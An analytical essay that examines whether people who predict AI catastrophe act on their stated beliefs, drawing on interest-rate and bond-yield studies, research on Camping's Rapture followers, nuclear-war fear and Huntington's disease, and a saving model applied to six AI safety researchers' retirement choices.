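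Cowen doesn't count the Nvidia shares, because a share can earn a normal return even if its buyer is wrong about AI. He is right that they don't show whether someone expects doom, since an optimist would buy them too. By the same reasoning, a person's lack of puts is evidence against her sincerity only if she has said that she expects a visible disaster before the end. She may also simply be one of the many people who never buy options.

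### Interest rates

A convinced investor might see no point in shorting the market but still decide to stop saving. If enough people did that, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea in January 2023 to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI any time soon, whether it turned out well or badly. They start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

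Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

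Rates were far below that. The real rate on 30-year US government debt ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues also showed that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates had tended to be followed by a decade or more of faster growth. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise. Chow and colleagues ran no formal statistical tests, and the overlapping periods in their data make the link between rates and growth look stronger than it is.

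Their evidence on extinction is more limited. They found almost no research on interest rates and existential risk, so they relied on studies of individuals whose life expectancy had changed.

Moderate fears are hard to detect in interest rates. In the equation, a steady risk of extinction adds roughly its annual rate to ρ. If every investor accepted Hubinger's figure of 10% within ten years, ten-year rates would rise by about one percentage point, and 30-year rates would rise by only about a third of a point if the danger ended after the decade. A 50% chance within ten years would add about seven points to ten-year rates, which would be easy to detect.

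In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought growth of 30% a year would show up clearly in interest rates, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole put the chance of doom within ten years below 50%, but poor evidence on whether they would put it at 10%.

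One objection to this argument is that a few well-informed investors can't correct the market. If they bet on rising rates and other investors don't come to agree in time, their money stays tied up until they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. They might as well spend more on themselves instead, but no small group can spend enough to move interest rates. On this view, rates reflect the beliefs of the investors who hold most of the money, and a minority could be right for years without affecting rates.

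Economists also disagree about which way rates would move. If people become less certain about the future, they may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. The paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents a model in which rates rise substantially before the technology arrives, because each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth at that point.

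### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how yields on US government bonds, the returns investors get by buying at the current price, change when investors learn something new about AI. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these releases, yields on some longer-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

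To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, they found that if releases had no effect, changes at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) and about 13% of the time using 30 (p = 0.132). A second test gave weaker results for both windows.

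They then split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The drop in yields was concentrated in the 17 cases where the date moved earlier.

Under the simple equation, yields should have risen if investors had treated each better AI model as a sign that extinction or enormous wealth was nearer, but on average they fell. In a similar economic model, that fall corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an end to scarcity. It could equally reflect slightly lower expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, and they say they can't tell from their data why yields fell.

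Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest a more optimistic explanation: faster growth would raise much more tax revenue and make government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. They also report that expected inflation, measured by the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields, fell around the releases. This counts against fear of extinction as the explanation for the whole movement, because both kinds of bond would be equally worthless if everyone died.

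Bond yields can't show whether a particular researcher expects the catastrophe she describes, because they reflect the views of everyone who lends to the US government, roughly in proportion to how much money they have. Kung and Paron put the market value of that debt at about $32 trillion, so its yield would hardly move if every AI safety researcher stopped saving.

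## How much sincere expectations of death or disaster change behaviour

Critics who treat paying into a pension as evidence of pretence assume that most people who sincerely expected a catastrophe would stop. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption on people who expected the world to end on a particular Saturday, Americans who feared nuclear war, and families with a fatal inherited disease. Some changed their behaviour almost completely, and others hardly at all. Sincerity seems to explain little of the difference. The more important factors were how likely they thought the disaster was, how soon they expected it, and whether what they could do would have helped.

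### Near-certainty with a date

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed the planet on 21 October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Journalists reported that some followers were running down their bank accounts or closing their businesses, but we can't tell from these reports how many did so, or whether some did it to impress each other.

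For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study on the two Sundays before the date and offered people $5 that day or a larger sum four weeks later. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If so, they drew a ball. If she had circled the amount on it, she received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise she received a $5 cheque she could cash at once.

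This procedure gives people no reason to misstate what they want. Someone who would wait for $20 but circles only amounts above $100, to seem hard to please, gets $5 if the ball drawn is for $60.

The researchers made the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon and judge the world, but they believe nobody can know the date. The median Adventist would wait four weeks for $7 instead of taking $5 now, which is a typical level of impatience in such experiments. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 preferred the immediate $5 to any later amount up to $500, and the other would have waited for $200.

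A short calculation gives the least confidence that would explain this. Let p be a follower's probability that the Rapture comes on time, and let δ be the fraction of a dollar's value that remains when she has to wait four weeks for it. She is indifferent between $5 now and V later when

5 = δ × (1 − p) × V

The Adventists' median answer implies that δ is 5/7. If V is at least $500, then p is at least 1 − 7/500, or 98.6%. This fits the followers' near-unanimous claim to be certain.

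The experiment is a clean test because it avoids most of the problems with inferring belief from conduct. A cheque dated after 21 May was worthless if Camping was right and worth up to $500 if he was wrong, so it is clear what the money would mean to a follower in each case. Accepting the later money would have harmed nobody and required no change in how followers lived. They chose in private, so they had little to gain by showing off. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood the choice or didn't trust the researchers to pay. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky also sets money now against money after the date, but Yudkowsky promised to repay only twice what he received, while Camping's followers turned down a hundred times the immediate payment.

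The sample was tiny, and about half the people approached withdrew after reading the consent form. Some refused because they saw the draw as gambling or taking part as work on the Sabbath, so the experiment probably missed some of the strictest believers.

It is harder to rule out that followers refused the later money in order to be good believers. They thought that only complete faith would save them, and circling an amount would have meant admitting doubt on paper. Augenblick and colleagues propose a similar theory, in which people choose to believe because they think belief earns salvation, and they regard the resulting belief as sincere. But someone with only belief in belief might have made the same choice, and it would not have cost her much. If her choices counted, a complete disbeliever could expect about $79 from circling every amount above $5, so refusing them all cost her $74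 on average. The researchers gave some people a 6% chance that their choices would count and others a 50% chance, so the expected cost was about $4 or $37. The higher cost made no detectable difference, but 23 people are too few to show that it had no effect. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from offering the thousands or millions of dollars that might have tempted someone to waver.

Followers' behaviour after the date passed is better evidence that they had expected something to happen, because they had to invent their excuses afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky's dragon owner has his ready before the test. They had been posting farewells on a message board about the prophecy. The Rapture was supposed to begin at sunset in New Zealand. Two hours later, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that Camping had misunderstood biblical time and that it would begin at midnight in Jerusalem.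 When midnight passed there too, somebody pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. Followers kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

### A moderate chance with no date

The Adventists are in some ways a better comparison for people who worry about AI. On average they put the chance of Judgment Day coming within their lifetimes at about 40%, yet they made ordinary choices about money. They would have made the same choices if they were completely sincere. For someone with 40 years left to live, 40% is about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% over four weeks. Such a person should therefore want less than a cent more than the $7 they would have asked for anyway. The experiment easily detected near-certainty, but it can't detect a belief this weak over so short a period.

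Saving is a better place to look, because people save for decades ahead and even a small annual risk adds up. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod suggested that this fear had reduced saving in the United States, because people who expect a shorter future have less reason to put off spending. He added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for the private saving rate since the Second World War. His measures included the amount of press coverage of nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. In all his tests, saving fell by a large and statistically significant amount when the threat rose.

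Slemrod did not think this was conclusive. He had only a few decades of data, during which inflation, taxes and pensions were also changing. The clock also reflects the views of a magazine's editors rather than those of savers. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) also links greater fear to lower saving, this time across countries, but countries differ in many ways that affect saving.

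The best evidence from this period links individuals' fear of nuclear war to their saving. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. Their past changes in saving also fit the theory that fear of war reduces saving, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

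This is still only a correlation. A bad year may leave someone both gloomy about war and short of money, and researchers can adjust only for the differences the survey measured. A statistically significant effect can also be too small to notice in any one household. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, according to Gallup figures that Russett and Slemrod cite, yet Americans kept taking out 30-year mortgages.

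In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. People in Pittsburgh gave an average chance of one in three that a nuclear war would happen in their lifetimes, and people in Chicago gave one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most rarely worried about it. They told pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing else, such as writing to politicians, giving money to campaigns or signing petitions.

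Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend says she is afraid if anyone asks, but she seldom thinks about it, believes she can't change her odds, and carries on with her normal life. Some people call her brave, and others think she is in denial. Carrying on as normal would be a poor reason to conclude that she didn't believe her doctor.

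The comparison doesn't make the inaction less strange, because, as Fiske says, most people who received such a diagnosis would be very upset. People may have been calmer about nuclear war partly because they pictured it vaguely, as general ruin. They mentioned damaged buildings more than dead people. In November 1983 the television film *The Day After* showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack in detail. Americans thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, whether or not they had watched the film, and expected the aftermath to be worse. Some rang an anti-nuclear phone line, mainly to ask for information. But the film had no measurable effect on the policies they supported, and the White House did not receive a large number of letters. If vivid images work the same way with AI, a frightening demonstration might make people feel the danger for a while without changing much of what they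 do.

### Acts that would help if the worst happened

A small minority did act on their fear of nuclear war. Fiske found that they differed from everyone else less in their opinions than in how often they thought about the danger and whether they believed they could do something about it. Anti-nuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one, so they wrote letters and raised money. Survivalists thought that citizens couldn't prevent a war but could survive it, so they built shelters and stored food. Because the two groups disagreed about what would help, neither was hypocritical for not doing what the other did.

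The clearest evidence that people respond to an expected disaster when acting would help comes from Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness that gradually destroys a person's ability to move and think, usually from middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and a person with the mutation can expect to need years of nursing. *Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) found that carriers of the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

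The insurance pays out in the future that carriers have reason to fear, and they can buy it without giving up their ordinary lives. Yet even if carriers are five times as likely as the general population to have it, most of them may not. If 5% of the general population had this insurance, 25% of carriers would, and an observer who took the lack of a policy as proof of disbelief would be wrong about many of the other 75%.

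Education is a harder decision, because it takes time and money now and its benefits come over decades. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compared people with and without the Huntington's mutation who had started with the same risk of inheriting it. Since chance decides which children inherit the mutation, the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so a 10% shorter life expectancy went with about a 10% fall in attendance. An earlier version of the paper (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) estimated an elasticity of 0.4 for completing college, so the result depends on whether one measures attendance or completion. Some of the difference between the groups could also come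 from early symptoms that make studying harder, rather than from expecting a short life.

Still, this is probably the best available estimate of how much expecting to die early affects a major life decision. People seem to respond roughly in proportion to the years they expect to lose, and they don't all abandon their plans.

### Weak responses by sincere people

People with a parent who had Huntington's can take an inexpensive, perfectly predictive genetic test, but few take it before they have symptoms. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* that people who hadn't taken the test made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved differently.

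The untested people were also optimistic about their health when asked, so their words and conduct agreed, though neither matched their actual risk. They were therefore not simply failing to act on a risk they knew about, as it first appears. Oster and colleagues suggest that people partly choose what to believe. In their explanation, a hopeful belief makes the years before the illness happier but leads to some worse decisions, and for many people the added happiness outweighs the harm from those decisions.

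Critics accuse people who worry about AI of announcing a high p(doom), such as 40%, and then ignoring it. Someone protecting her peace of mind would be expected to do nearly the opposite, by avoiding the subject or settling on a low p(doom). The Huntington's research is therefore a better guide to people who have decided not to think about AI risk than to those who talk about it constantly. It also weakens any argument that a risk must be small because the people exposed to it live normally.

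A sincere person's response can also look weak because she changed her mind recently and hasn't revisited older decisions. If her p(doom) has just risen from 2% to 20%, she may still be making the same monthly pension contribution because she hasn't reviewed it. A decision she has had to make since then, such as whether to take a job with a better pension but a lower salary, would be much better evidence of what she believes.

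### How large a response to expect from belief in AI catastrophe

These results allow a rough estimate of how differently a sincere believer would live. Imagine a 20-year-old who would normally expect to live another 60 years but sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within the next ten. If such a catastrophe would come after five years on average, her remaining life expectancy is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 5, or 49 years, which is 18% less than before. If 60% of people like her would normally go to college, and attendance falls in proportion to life expectancy, as it roughly did with Huntington's, then 49% of those who sincerely believe in the 20% risk would still go.

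The last column of the table shows what the same beliefs imply for a choice like the one Camping's followers faced, but with a wait of ten years instead of four weeks. It leaves out interest and ordinary impatience.

| Chance that AI kills everyone within ten years | Remaining life expectancy at 20 | Proportion who go to college | Sum in ten years worth $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 years | 60% | $100 |
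| 10% | 54.5 years | 55% | $111 |
| 20% | 49 years | 49% | $125 |
| 50% | 32.5 years | 33% | $200 |
| 99% | 5.6 years | 6% | $10,000 |

The bottom row extrapolates the Huntington's result far beyond what the researchers measured, but the pattern is clear enough. At 10% or 20%, most people who would have gone to college anyway still go, and the change in how much they value future money is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in patience. At 99%, almost nobody should make long-term investments for their own benefit.

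An observer can use the table to work out how much an ordinary decision should lower his confidence that someone is sincere. Suppose he is 70% sure that a student holds the belief she states, and thinks that if she doesn't, she is as likely to go to college as anyone else. Learning that she has enrolled should lower his confidence to about 66% if she claims a 20% risk, 56% if she claims 50%, and 18% if she claims 99%. Bloom's question was therefore a good test of a professor who claimed 99%, but it would reveal very little about Hubinger, whose figure is just over 10%.

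The Huntington's studies don't apply exactly to AI. A person with Huntington's expects the world to go on without her, so she may save for her children, and her insurer will still exist to pay for her care. Someone who expects everyone to die has no heirs to save for and can't insure against it, so a given chance of extinction should reduce her saving more than the same chance of dying alone. Education choices are also harder to interpret, because a student who expects AI to do most jobs may skip college as worthless even if she thinks AI poses no danger. Even with these differences, belief in a 10% risk would be hard to detect from one person's behaviour.

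Very few people in the AI debate resemble Camping's followers, who were almost certain that the world would end within two weeks and thought that doubting it might keep them out of heaven. Their behaviour still shows that people can act on a prediction that nothing in their daily lives supports, so a critic can fairly expect something similar from anyone who claims to be just as sure and gives a date just as close.

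Fear of nuclear war is the closest comparison, because nuclear war also threatened nearly everyone, had no set date, and was something most people knew about only from what others told them. On that evidence, an ordinary American who tells a pollster that AI may well destroy humanity, and then changes nothing, is behaving much as sincere people did in the 1980s. AI safety researchers are more like Fiske's activists, in that they think about the danger all the time and many of them believe they can reduce it. We should expect their belief to change their behaviour more than the public's does. But Fiske's activists acted on their belief by doing things they thought might prevent a war, and most of them had no reason to prepare for living through one. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely to show it in her choice of work or her politics than in her pension.

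## Saving for retirement

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely an AI catastrophe was and whether the worry had changed how they saved and invested, a question critics often ask. The table combines two accounts of their answers, *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα and a shorter summary in Mint.

| Researcher | Estimate | Period | Conduct |
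|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction unless humanity changes course | The next century | Pays the maximum into his retirement accounts |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, mostly the next 2 to 20 years | Plans for retirement largely as he would anyway |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction | Possibly the next five years | Spends no time on retirement planning |
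| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction | The next ten years | Has stopped saving for retirement |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction, 5% of it in the next few years | The next several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Thinks extinction possible, and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely without precautions | Five years for the Covid-scale disaster | Has changed nothing |

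Among the six, p(doom) is a poor predictor of who saves for retirement. The two people with the highest estimates both save, and the two who have given up on retirement have estimates in the middle. Business Insider picked the six, who described their own finances, and warned readers that they might not be representative, so their answers don't show what AI researchers in general do. They do show that a high p(doom) doesn't always stop people from saving.

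Some of the mismatch arises because the estimates cover different periods. If the danger is the same every year, a 99.9% chance over a century is about 6.7% a year, or 50% over ten years. Mowshowitz's 70%, if spread over 20 years in the same way, is about 45% over ten. Krueger and Soares then have the highest ten-year estimates, though not by much, and Gleave's is far below those of the other four who gave a number. The order makes more sense this way, but it is still odd that one person at 50% saves as much as he can while another just above 50% saves nothing.

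### Those who have stopped

Soares had already told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*), a remark that Tangermann repeated. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he still had a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google but hadn't contributed to it for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

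Headlines emphasized the decade, probably too much. Americans contribute to a 401(k) from their wages through their employer, so Soares couldn't have kept contributing to Google's plan after he left in 2014. His plain statement that he does not save for retirement is better evidence. Even so, an estimate he gave in 2026 for the next ten years can't explain a decision he made around 2016, unless he expected something similar at the time.

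Krueger's answer is also less definite than it looks, because someone who spends no time on retirement planning may still have a pension. Many employers enrol their staff automatically. He gave up more in his other decisions. He says he gave up enormous financial incentives by working on the danger instead of for technology companies, and he has chosen not to have children.

Other evidence is even thinner. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that when he thinks about how much to save for retirement, he wonders whether humanity will make it that far, but he didn't say what he had decided (Fortune (2025) has the full post). One reader replied to the Effective Altruism Forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* with "Datapoint: I put money in my pension." On LessWrong, two early replies to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) were both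 against stopping. One of the two commenters was trying to be more careful with money because they thought things were about to get strange.

Mowshowitz says in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that Cold War nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, famously paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live to retirement. A reader who looked for a source couldn't find one.

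Some of the most believable reports describe small changes. Under the same post, a 34-year-old plans to keep saving, but less than they did a few years ago, and to stop putting off things worth doing. Another commenter eats out more and rents a slightly nicer flat, and accepts having to spend less or work longer if 2050 turns out to be normal. A critic who asked only whether they were saving for retirement could miss these changes, because the first would say yes and the second might too.

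### How much a doomed saver should save

A standard economic model shows how large a change to expect. Imagine a woman dividing a fixed sum between two periods of equal length, now and old age. She earns no interest and is not impatient. Let p be the chance that she will never be able to use what she saves. Let g be her aversion to risk, which sets how quickly money gains value to her as she runs short of it. If her spending halves, an extra pound becomes worth 2^g times as much to her, which is twice as much when g is 1 and eight times as much when g is 3. Economists often use values of g roughly between 1 and 3.

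She should keep saving until a pound is worth the same to her in either period, counting the later pound at only 1 − p of its value because she may not live to spend it. If s is the share she saves, that means

1 / (1 − s)^g = (1 − p) / s^g

and solving for s gives

s = r / (1 + r), where r = (1 − p)^(1/g)

If there is no danger, she saves half. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which her spending would have to rise, in both periods, to make up for ignoring the danger and saving half anyway.

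| Chance the money is never usable (p) | Share saved, g = 1 | Share saved, g = 3 | Cost of saving half regardless, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 6% |
| 70% | 23% | 40% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9% | 98% |

As p rises, saving falls slowly at first, because a woman who cuts it will be poor in the one future where she needs the money. Cutting her saving in proportion to p would be too much. At a p of 40%, that would leave her saving 60% of the normal amount, when she should still save 75% if g is 1 and 92% if g is 3.

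The cost column may matter more than the shares. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of just over 10% but never changes her pension contributions loses the equivalent of about a thousandth of her spending. Reading the forms would be more trouble than that, so her failure to adjust is no sign of disbelief.

### Which of the six are consistent

Gleave and Kirsch can hold their stated views and still save for retirement. At 15%, the model has a saver put away 92% of the normal amount if g is 1 and 97% if g is 3, a cut too small to notice. The catastrophe Kirsch thinks quite likely would leave nearly everybody alive and still in need of a pension. He told Business Insider that he understands why some researchers stop saving but wouldn't recommend it, because so much is uncertain and people can still change the outcome.

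Given his 70% estimate, Mowshowitz should save a little under half the normal amount if g is 1, but 80% of it if g is 3. In 2023 he advised saving "most (but not all)" of the usual amount, which is about right for a cautious man with a family. His conduct would be harder to defend if he didn't much mind being poor.

Critics would single out Yampolskiy, who says that even a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would rather not be poor if he survives. This argument doesn't justify paying in the maximum. With those odds, a saver should put away 0.1% of her money if g is 1 and 9% if g is 3. To justify saving 40%, she would need a g of about 17, which is an extraordinary fear of poverty.

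But the 99.9% is for the whole century. For somebody 20 years from retirement, 6.7% a year adds up to a 75% chance that the money is never usable, and the model's result is then 20% or 39%, depending on g. His estimate also assumes that humanity carries on as it is, so his overall expectation may be lower. Ημέρα adds that he is comfortable enough to pay in the maximum and avoids luxuries. American law caps annual contributions to these accounts, and the cap may be a modest share of a professor's income. So his saving is compatible with his estimate, although he gave a bad reason for it. The same defence would not work for the professor who told Bloom's festival audience that the chance was 99% in about ten years.

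In the model, saving nothing is best only if p is 100%, because the imaginary woman has no other money and would starve without savings. This seems to go against Soares and Krueger, but a real person may have an old account, a public pension or the ability to work for longer. If these would let her spend half as much in old age as she does now, she should stop saving once 1 − p falls below (1/2)^g, which means a p above 50% if g is 1, or above 87.5% if g is 3. Soares has his Google account, so "more than 50%" could be high enough for him to stop saving.

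People who stop saving can also start again. Someone who plans to save the same amount every year for 40 years, earning 5% a year after inflation, would lose about a quarter of her final savings by skipping the first five years. She could make up the loss by saving a third more in each remaining year. That might be acceptable to somebody like Krueger, who thinks the worst may come within five years. Skipping the first ten years would cost the saver about 45% of her final savings, so the case for waiting to see what happens weakens the longer she waits.

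A person whose p(doom) is 50% to 75% can therefore sensibly save nothing, or most of what she would have saved anyway. An observer who knows only how much she saves learns very little about her p(doom).

### Jobs, returns, tax and peace of mind

The model leaves out Gleave's reason for saving more. He fears that superintelligent AI will take many people's jobs, and he will need the money if it takes his.

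A small extension shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose a woman has 100 now, expects to earn 80 later, and has a g of 1. If she has no worries about AI, she saves 10 and has 90 to spend in each period. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will cut her later income to 20 if everyone survives. If she also puts the chance of doom at 15%, she should save about 25. She would go back to saving 10 only if she put the chance of doom at 50%. So someone who expects AI either to kill her or to make her unemployable could save the same amount as someone who never thinks about AI.

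Gleave has chosen investments that should do well if AI takes his job. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, he owns shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, and in the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, but keeps about half his money in broad global index funds. If AI turns out not to matter much, he expects to lose money on the shares but to have many years of wages to make up the loss. Yampolskiy deliberately avoids investing in the labs building advanced AI. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have little reason to avoid them, though doing so may cost Yampolskiy nothing if his other shares do just as well.

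Soares doesn't share Gleave's worry. Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* quotes him predicting full employment until "the moment before we're all killed off". He was partly joking, but somebody who expects to earn wages until he dies doesn't need savings in case he loses them. He and Gleave disagree about how things would go wrong, as well as how likely that is.

High returns can be a reason to save more or to save less. If AI goes well and savings grow tenfold, a woman who wants the money only for her own comfort will be rich whatever she does. With a g of 1 she should save the same as before, and with a g of 3 she should save less. The case for saving less is weaker if she wants to give the money away or use it to affect how AI turns out, since a pound spent on other people doesn't lose its value just because she is comfortable. This is partly why Mowshowitz says that "build up asset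 value over time" describes the aim better than "save for retirement".

Tax rules matter too, because p is the chance that the money is never usable, and people can often use retirement money before they retire. An American who empties her account early usually pays income tax and a 10% penalty, and Mowshowitz reckons that getting the money takes about a week. He points out that after not very many years the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. An employer's contribution can outweigh the penalty immediately. If a worker puts in $1,000 and her employer adds $500, she has $1,350 after the penalty, compared with $1,000 if she had taken the money as wages, with income tax still to pay in both cases. Some plans make her wait until she leaves the job to withdraw the money, or take back the employer's share if she leaves too soon. Under other plans, she can come out ahead by contributing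 even if she is sure she will never reach 65. In Britain, where people can't normally touch a private pension before 55, the same contribution is better evidence of how long a worker expects the world to last.

Saving for retirement can also bring comfort. Mowshowitz told Business Insider that planning for retirement gives him and his family security. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Rational retirement plans* says that the main attraction is a sense of normalcy, and that for them it has no large downside. At a p(doom) of 10%, saving as usual sacrifices so little that even slight comfort would make up for it, so it hardly matters that nobody can check whether the comfort is real or an excuse. At 70%, the comfort would have to be worth as much as a 17% rise in spending (if g is 1), and a critic could reasonably ask whether it is.

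People also have reasons not to save that have nothing to do with AI. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* argues that if a person is just a chain of psychological connections, saving for her distant old age is rather like saving for someone else's.

### Giving up saving because everything will be fine

According to Mint, Musk said in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement" over the next 10 or 20 years. He thought AI, robots and cheap energy would make goods so plentiful that savings would be irrelevant, not that people would die before they retired. He later wrote on X that saving for the distant future was "pointless". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reports that remark alongside objections from specialists in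 pensions and personal finance.

In the saving model, doom and abundance have the same effect, because money is no use to a person who is dead or to one who can have whatever she wants for free. Someone who expects doom with a probability of 60% and abundance with a probability of 10% has a p of 70%, the total chance that the money will be no use. Someone who expects 10% doom and 60% abundance has the same p and should save the same amount. An observer who takes an empty retirement account as a sign of sincere fear will therefore count some of the industry's most optimistic people as frightened. Musk's own account would reveal little about his beliefs, since a man with $868.5 billion has no need to save, whatever he expects.

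The specialists who disagreed with Musk mostly doubted that the gains from AI would be shared evenly. Olivia Mitchell, who directs a pensions research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepted that AI could raise productivity and cut costs but said that retirement security would still depend heavily on personal savings. Kristin Pugh, a wealth manager, noted that earlier technologies had raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly. If they are right, economy-wide abundance adds less to p than Musk supposes, because a particular saver may not get her share. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist but still disagrees with Musk, and says she has already bet on AI through the shares in her index fund.

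Journalists have confused the expectation of full automation with the expectation of extinction. In the Atlantic article that also featured Soares, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said everything would be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings. Tangermann retold this as Hendrycks expecting humanity to be gone by then. Hendrycks does take extinction seriously, but full automation would make savings less useful even if everybody lived. Tangermann also doesn't say whether Hendrycks has stopped saving.

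To tell people who expect abundance from people who expect doom, an observer would need to look at a choice that helps under abundance but not under doom. Looking after one's health may be one. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases by 2040 has an unusually good reason to quit smoking now, while someone who expects AI to kill her by then has less reason than most people.

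## Having children

Retirement savings are useless after extinction, but a child born before it will have had some years of life. Critics who point to the toddlers of people with a high p(doom) argue that nobody who expected AI to kill everyone within ten years would have a child, so a researcher with a new baby can't really expect it. This argument assumes that a life likely to be cut short is not worth starting. A woman who rejects that assumption can sincerely put the risk at 40% and still have a baby.

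### Opposite decisions

In December 2022 a LessWrong user who had always wanted children asked whether AI timelines were now too short to have them. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a former OpenAI researcher, answered that shorter timelines were the reason he had no second child. His probability for 2040 had risen from 30% to more than 70%, and his timelines had shortened again since. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who claimed to be about as pessimistic as any forecaster, replied that they were having a child that year and offered this as an example of acting on what they said.

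Kokotajlo's answer is the more useful evidence because he can be compared with his earlier self. He already had one child, so he presumably had nothing against being a parent, and he says he stopped at one because his forecast changed. But this is his own explanation, given in 2022, and parents stop at one child for many reasons. His percentages were also about when powerful AI would arrive, not how likely it was to kill anyone.

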